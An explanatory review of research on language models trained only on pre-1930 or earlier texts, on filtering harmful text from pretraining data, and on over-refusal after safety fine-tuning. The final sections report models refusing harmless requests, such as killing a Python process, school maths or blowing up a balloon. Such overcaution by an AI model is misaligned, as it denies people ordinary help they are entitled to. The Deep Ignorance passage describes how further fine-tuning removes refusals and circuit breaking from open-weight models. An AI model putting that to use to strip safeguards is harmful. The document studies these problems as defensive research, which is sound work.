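Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. Using bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently.

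Suppose a sentence of 50 bytes contains ten tokens, and a model gives each a probability of 1/64. Each token then takes 6 bits to encode, since 64 is 2⁶, and the sentence's score is 60/50 = 1.2 bits per byte. If two of the tokens name an unfamiliar invention and each has a probability of 1/65,536, they take 16 bits each. The total rises to 80 bits and the score to 1.6.

Levine and colleagues measured how improbable Talkie rated the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. This measure, called surprisal, increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

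Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They then took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how well the model predicted each description together with its year. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones, where a lower score means better prediction. Llama 3.1, a modern model, scored fairly evenly across the decades, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

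Some of TypewriterLM's increase may come from the year rather than the event, since a date like 1987 rarely appears in old books. Kocur's test avoids this problem by putting old and new words into matching sentences. For the largest of Kocur's models, vocabulary from after 1918 took about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than vocabulary from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

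A model may assign a high probability to text about an event and still be unable to recall the event. Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,744 of the events and had a modern language model judge the answers. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and other correct details for 6.2% of events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for talkie.

The table shows how these models did on two standard tests. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900, while GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B were trained on modern text. ARC-Easy contains school science questions. HellaSwag asks which sentence best continues a description, often of an everyday scene. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test. Luo and colleagues removed the HellaSwag questions that depend on modern life, then had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the others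 in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag, modern wording | HellaSwag, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
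| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing the modern topics hardly changed the scores, but rewriting the questions in older English raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM by about four points and lowered those of the two modern models by seven and twelve. With the old wording, talkie came within two points of Qwen3-4B. Modern models therefore depend on familiar language too, and ordinary tests don't show this because their questions use the same kind of English as the web.

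### How later knowledge gets in

All these results depend on the cutoff. Leakage, the presence of later text in the training data, is hard to prevent because a catalogue date may not apply to every page of a book. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie still named Franklin D. Roosevelt when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, and listed laws he had signed. It also produced some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

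Luo and colleagues traced some of their leaks to a likely source, publications issued in series. The recorded date for a series can be the year it started, so later volumes passed the filter. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because of a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that started in 1789.

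Searching the text for later dates doesn't solve the problem. Kocur found an old encyclopedia in which the transcription software had turned 1289 into 1989, and a document about a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968. But 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s ended up in the corpus because the library had classified the works by literary period, not translation date. Kocur estimates that text of this kind makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the 3.1-billion-word corpus, or roughly one to 12 million words.

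Modern influence can also enter when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first training conversations from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but used Claude, a modern model, to grade talkie's answers. After this stage, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if its words came from a document published before the cutoff or from a short list of common grammatical words. Modern models still helped to select the answers and write some of the questions.

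Leakage undermines any conclusion that depends on what a model hasn't read. If a model with a 1930 cutoff describes a helicopter patented in 1935, one misdated journal in its training data could explain it. Tests for leakage can also miss a lot. Under a lenient standard that did not require the right year, one version of TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about only 0.6% of events after its cutoff. But it did so for only 20.3% of earlier events, so its training data could have covered many later events that it couldn't recall.

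### Old ideas of what is normal

Models trained on old texts reproduce old prejudices. Kocur's models produced antisemitic statements, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff reproduced views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy that are offensive today. Old associations also affect how models define ordinary words. TypewriterLM described a wheel as a disc that a locomotive turns and a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses.

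The amount of training text from each period matters, as well as the cutoff date. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, found that talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. Talkie's training text covers about a century, but probably contains more from the later decades, when publishers produced more books. Talkie therefore tends to sound more modern than a typical 19th-century passage.

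In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) suggest that a model's mistakes can reveal how people of a period thought. They trained a model on text from 1800 to 1875, in which masculine pronouns were five times as common as feminine ones. The model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung", which they consider a plausible Victorian explanation of an unknown thing, but it could equally be nonsense from a weak model. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the same project's model scored 25.9% on HellaSwag, about the level of guessing, and gave no fully correct answer about any event before its cutoff.

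In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie for moral judgments on 12 situations adapted from old opinion polls, such as a married woman taking a paid job even though her husband can support the household. They then had 240 people in Britain and the United States try to predict the judgments of either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model. At the start, participants gave an average rating of about 5.5 out of 7 for how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average fell to 4.66 in the talkie group and to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Many participants also questioned talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but not in its judgments of particular groups.

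The experiment measured how people today see the past, so it can't establish that talkie's judgments match those of 1930. Yakura and colleagues warn against reading them that way, because surviving texts over-represent people who could write and get published. Polls are an imperfect check, since the earliest of these questions dates from 1936. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also loose, because the two models differ in size and style as well as cutoff, and participants knew talkie was a historical model. Talkie's web-trained twin would be a closer control.

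Fine-tuning can also hide attitudes a model learned from old texts. For *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla removed strong opinions, political positions and some moral judgments from the conversations used to tune the model. If that version avoids a moral question, the tuning may be the reason, rather than the old books.

None of these studies tested what the models treat as dangerous. A simple test would be to ask talkie about the radium tonics that companies sold as medicine in the 1920s.

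### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes Hla's attempt at a similar test. Hla took a model trained on pre-1900 data and gave it descriptions of physical phenomena, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, an important source of general relativity. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without explaining the phenomena.

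Hla's test was harder than the one Hassabis proposed in one respect, because a model whose texts end in 1899 also has to find special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. The lift experiment made it easier, though, by supplying an idea that Einstein had to think of himself. Hla trained another version of the model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics, but choosing those observations with hindsight gives the model hints about where to look. Some data from after 1900 leaked into the standard GPT-1900, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so even a success by that version would have been doubtful. Hla has also trained a version without that data.

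#### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot take the step Einstein took. Zahavy distinguishes induction, which finds general rules in many examples, from deduction, which works out what follows from given premises, and abduction, which invents an explanation for a surprising fact.

Zahavy thinks induction could not have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory made almost no errors. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction could not have supplied the theory's basic principles either, because they are premises and not conclusions. Einstein found them by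 imagining physical situations, and Zahavy thinks AI would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to do the same.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations, and derive general relativity from the assumptions available to Einstein in 1915. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* adds that language models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. Zahavy claims, however, that they cannot invent an explanation for which no model exists in language.

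If so, a model might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap that Zahavy considers impossible. Zahavy says Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, so a complete library from 1911 would contain that insight. Much of the remaining work was searching for equations that fitted the physical principles, and Zahavy compares this search to what current AI systems can do. The argument about prediction errors is also weaker for a language model, because it learns to predict what physicists wrote, not where planets will be. A conflict between theories motivated Einstein, and a model can find such conflicts in text.

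An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports a more limited version of Zahavy's concern. As 张 reports, they gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, wrong law for each system instead of finding one law of gravity. More data of the same kind may therefore not be enough to make a model find the simplest explanation.

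#### Small models and old libraries

The failures so far are weak evidence for Zahavy's position, because these models are small and learned from small amounts of noisy text. GPT-1900 learned from 22 billion tokens, about a twelfth as many as talkie. Nobody would have expected GPT-2 XL to discover general relativity, and even talkie beats it by only five points on ARC-Easy and three on HellaSwag in modern wording, though by 11 in old wording.

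These failures also don't set a limit on current frontier models, which are far larger and have proved major open theorems. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced new abstractions, though on a small scale and while combining ideas already in the literature. Zahavy could reply that mathematical proof is deduction. The relativity test can't settle the dispute for frontier models, because their training data includes Einstein's answer.

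A larger model trained on old texts could be a fairer test, but the supply of such texts is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A stronger model would probably require better transcriptions, or learning methods that extract more from the same books.

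## Removing dangerous or toxic text before training

Developers of current language models more often want to exclude particular subjects or kinds of language than everything written after a cutoff date. They use data filtering, which means deleting chosen text before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is too large for people to read, so developers have to use software to select what to delete.

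### What filters remove by accident

The crudest filter deletes every page that contains a word on a list. A quality classifier scores each page, for example on how educational it is, and developers keep the highest-scoring pages. Topic classifiers estimate whether a page deals with an unwanted subject, and toxicity classifiers estimate whether it contains abuse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal information, and plan to detect individual harms as well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers often don't document how much text they removed.

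Word lists have the best-documented side effects. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus of 156 billion English tokens used to train some of the largest models of the time. C4's creators had removed pages containing any word on a public list of obscene words, which was originally used to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained, so they held 21% of the text.

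Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identities they checked, sexual orientations were most strongly linked with deletion. They also read a small sample of deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

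The word list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages after this filtering. The published figures imply that it made up only about 0.11% before, so the list worsened the shortage but did not cause most of it. These estimates are less certain for web pages because they come from software trained on tweets to identify dialects. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about minorities, but they did not test this.

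Filtering with a quality classifier can change the mix of subjects in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that even their largest models answered medical questions poorly after training on a general web corpus. They switched to a version of the corpus selected for educational value to get enough biomedical text. Quality classifiers also discard text that a model could have used. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, report that not filtering works best when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Their result concerns general ability, not the safety of what a model writes.

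Toxicity classifiers reproduce the biases in their labels, as they do on comment sites. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared two classifiers with two word lists on sentences from Common Crawl. One classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine the inside of a wart. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words used for C4 caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs caught a smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%).

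The study concludes that all the filters flag text about marginalised groups too often, but its evidence is much stronger for the list of sexual words than for the other three. The rates cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they do not give the share of all text about a group that a filter would delete. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure may be too high for filtered text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

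### Deep Ignorance

Filtering can also target a single field of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could keep a model from learning biology related to weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If developers train such a model to refuse dangerous questions, a user can undo the refusals with a little further training, because the model still has the knowledge.

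The filter had two stages. The first searched the training documents for key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which judged whether the content was really of concern. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

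O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For a strongly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a more weakly filtered model, they used the classifier during the last 50 billion tokens to keep harmless documents that the word list had caught, which nearly halved the share removed at that stage.

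The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge using public multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter version, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version.

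Filtering hardly changed the models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the general tests left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the dangerous material, so they could not show whether filtering had made the models less useful to people who study viruses for legitimate reasons.

The effect survived further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much of this training. One of these was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

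Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training, and continuing for longer would take little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable text would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the sensitive documents and test questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering also gave no protection when a prompt supplied the missing information, because the filtered models could read a passage and answer questions about it. Circuit breaking helped with that problem, and combining the two methods gave the broadest, though still incomplete, protection.

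O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter can remove one paragraph only by deleting the whole page. Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving biology. Their classifier considered the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In the more effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them.

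The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with only one 7,000th of the computation, and as well as the largest document-filtered model with about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect in larger models. The largest token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and about the same in other subjects.

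A model without medical knowledge can still produce fluent medical nonsense. One token-filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would want such a model to decline health questions. After brief training to do so, the model with blanked-out tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

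The method depends heavily on how accurate its classifier is. When Rathi and Radford deliberately reversed some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier but also made the model worse at everything else.

### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They used C4 as their clean text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and abusive discussion. They kept C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. At each step they trained two copies of a model with about a billion parameters.

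Perspective API, which mainly measures rudeness, then scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The uncorrected models became more toxic as 4chan's share of the training text rose to 20%. Li and colleagues also tried several ways to correct the models. One of these, steering, uses small classifiers to find directions in a model's internal state that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts that state away from toxicity as the model generates text. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text. At higher shares, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan.

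The table compares models whose training data was 0% and 10% 4chan on two sets of prompts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss means the correction has damaged the model's general ability. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Correction | ToxiGen toxicity, 0% | ToxiGen toxicity, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
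|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
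| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Every correction left the model whose training data was 10% 4chan less toxic than the clean one, though the size of the advantage depended on the test. Li and colleagues write that weak steering of the 4chan model beat all the alternatives while doing the least damage. It did beat even strong steering of the clean model on ToxiGen, but on RealToxicityPrompts strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score, 13.3 against 20.1. Strong steering of the 4chan model gave the lowest scores of all, but it raised the model's loss by 0.61, which means that the average probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half.

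#### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. They call a concept's largest overlap with any other concept its entanglement:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the directions for toxicity and frank talk about the body overlap by 0.8, moving the model ten units away from toxicity also moves it eight units away from frank talk. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only three units away from frank talk, so developers can steer harder without spoiling the model's other abilities.

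In a tiny artificial model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, rare patterns became less entangled as Li and colleagues added more examples of them. The evidence from the billion-parameter models is less direct. Classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average from the internal state of the model trained on 25% 4chan data than from that of the clean model, and they were very accurate on more parts of the 4chan model. A clearer representation of toxicity would explain this, but the result does not show that toxicity had become less entangled with other concepts.

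### Knowledge and tendencies

The two experiments are compatible. Training on clean text made the uncorrected model less toxic, and adding 4chan data gave an advantage only after correction. Li and colleagues also measured how a model writes, while O'Brien and colleagues measured what it knows.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from acquiring scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. Filtering may work less well against toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests, which are tendencies that require no precise knowledge. A model may even need to have seen examples of these tendencies to learn to avoid them.

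Their own results support this, because circuit breaking still worked on models that had never learned the dangerous biology. Correcting a model therefore does not seem to require that it first learn the dangerous facts. Rathi and Radford give a reason why toxicity is different. A model trained without medical text can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar vocabulary, but a model trained without insults has no such clue, because it has still seen most of the words in an insult used harmlessly. Consistent with this, their filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

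In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for harmful requests. They scored web pages for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then trained every model to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on all the text. The safest pages may also cover fewer subjects, so missing examples of harm are not the only possible cause of the increase.

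Maini and colleagues had more success adding text. The rate fell to 33.6% when they supplemented the safest pages with rewritten versions of less safe ones that explained the risks. Example refusals brought it down to 25.1%, and moral lessons to 20.0%. The rate fell to about 8% when they also tagged unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the model could later avoid continuations likely to carry the tag. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that adding synthetic text improved a model's behaviour, with no obvious need for a special filter.

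According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering out an entire scientific field can give durable protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. This fits poorly with O'Brien and colleagues' explanation, which implies that niche topics should be the easiest to keep out, because facts about them are just as precise and come from even fewer documents.

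The amount a model has to relearn may explain the pattern better. A model trained on the surrounding field but not the niche topic lacks only a few facts, which a little further training can supply. If the whole field was removed, the model also lacks the concepts those facts depend on. Rudeness is the easiest to restore because the model has already learned nearly everything rudeness requires from ordinary text. To test this, researchers could remove a field, a niche topic and a tone of voice from separate copies of one model and measure how much training restores each. The evidence so far comes from models of different sizes, with different filters and tests.

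Filtering may be hardest in subjects where harmful and useful knowledge are nearly the same. For example, it remains unclear whether filtering can limit a model's ability to break into computers without also making it worse at defending them.

### Training against the removed text

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi proposed in *DETER* using the deleted documents as negative examples. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous text. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, to make the model less likely to produce that text.

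They then trained each model further on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. "Unlearning" refers to a method applied to the document-filtered model after pretraining.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
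| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. On medical questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of further training.

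Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where its effect survived 300 million tokens. Much of the gap may come from the measure, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without necessarily becoming able to answer questions about their content. The models, subjects and filters also differed. Results on the value of token filtering vary even between similar tests. After token filtering, relearning took about nine times as much text as after document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest models, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's.

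#### Larger models

These experiments all used models with seven billion parameters or fewer. The best share of 4chan text was about 10% for a small model trained on little text, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment. Glarou and Jaggi caution that the growing benefit of suppression may not continue in larger models or extend to truly dangerous knowledge.

Filtering might also become less effective above some model size. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English pages.

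Developers of protein and DNA models also rely on filtering as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Further training on the excluded kind of data improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. Nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the filter's original effect is uncertain.

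A capable model could also look up information that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give software monitoring its written reasoning more chances to detect misuse.

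## What chatbots learn to refuse

Data filtering usually leaves a chatbot with plenty of knowledge that could do harm, so developers also teach it to refuse some requests. In safety fine-tuning, a model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model can then refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal.

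Training tries to minimise a weighted sum:

total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss on a request is low if the model gives a high probability to the response in the training data. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on refusing. The formula doesn't define harm, so the model has to infer it from whatever distinguishes the two groups of requests.

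### How a harmless phrase comes to look dangerous

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with a question much like "How do I kill a Python process?" The question is about closing a program that has stopped responding, but it contains the word "kill" and could almost be read as being about killing a snake.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and "How do I kill" opens 40 of the harmful requests but only one of the harmless ones. A model that relied on those words alone would estimate a 98% chance (40 in 41) that it should refuse. Adding 22,000 ordinary harmless requests, of which one in 1,000 opens with the same words, would lower that to 63% (40 in 63). Adding just 40 harmless "How do I kill" requests instead, about processes, weeds or time, would lower it to 49% (40 in 81). The phrase would then no longer help the model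 tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the model would have to take into account what the user wants to kill.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this idea. They use "refusal triggers" to mean the harmless parts of harmful training requests that become linked to refusal. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", which also occur in many innocent requests.

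To extract the triggers, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request. GPT-4o then rewrote the request to remove the harm but keep those events. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, the researchers repeated the extraction.

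A version of Llama 3 that had been altered so that it rarely refused requests turned down 3.6% of the rewritten ones before safety fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. When harmless examples received four-fifths of the weight, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for much looser rewrites, such as a request to discuss how to obtain documents safely from an office. Refusal therefore spread well beyond the original wording, though it became less frequent as the wording changed more.

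### 248 examples against 22,000

Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as a remedy. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on refusals plus 248 harmless examples made from the triggers, and another on the same refusals plus about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the results on five sets of harmless requests and the average for three sets of harmful ones. JailbreakBench's harmless requests mirror its harmful ones. For OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, the researchers used a hard subset.

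| Harmless examples in fine-tuning | Everyday requests refused | JailbreakBench refused | School maths refused | Database queries refused | OR-Bench refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5% | 10% | 0% | 0.8% | 17% | 83% |
| About 22,000 generic | 57% | 96% | 96% | 99% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| 248 matched | 21% | 56% | 1% | 5% | 59% | 4.4% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 generic ones, but reduced safety slightly. The researchers write that their method brought refusals below the original level, but in this experiment refusal rates on all five sets stayed above it.

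Xue and colleagues point out that words like "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous but are routine in database queries. That doesn't explain why a model with 22,000 examples of helpfulness would refuse to do school maths. A more general possibility is that the model learned a shortcut like the one found in the COVID-19 X-ray models, whose positive and negative images came from separate sources. If all the harmless requests come from Alpaca, a model can learn to answer whatever looks like Alpaca and refuse everything else. Matched examples block that shortcut because they differ from the harmful requests only in being harmless.

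Replacing the matched examples with looser rewrites of the same triggers gave further evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number. The refusal rate for everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% with moderately loose rewrites and to 60% with very loose ones, about as high as with Alpaca. The share of harmful requests answered on one test fell from 8% to about 4%.

Safety fell more when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them. Matched examples cut average over-refusal from 35% to 16%, but raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 3% to 13%. All the models were small, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A 96% refusal rate on school maths problems is far higher than any company would accept in a released chatbot, so the comparison between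 datasets is more informative than the rates themselves.

### The refusal sentence and the reasons

The way training data responds to harmful requests also affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided these responses into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned models that had no earlier instruction training, using 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests. They changed only the form of the responses to the harmful requests.

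They measured over-refusal with OKTest and *XSTest* (2023), two sets of harmless questions worded like harmful ones, and measured safety with the harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. The table gives the share of requests that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered.

| Response to harmful requests in training | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench answered | MaliciousInstruct answered |
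|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Reasons in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

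Removing the refusal sentence from the training data greatly reduced over-refusal. When someone asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both the refusal sentence and the reasons apologised and advised caution with balloons, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to do it. Reasons that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, helped more than vague references to "this kind of behavior". Safety was slightly worse on MaliciousInstruct but about the same on four tests with more adversarial wording.

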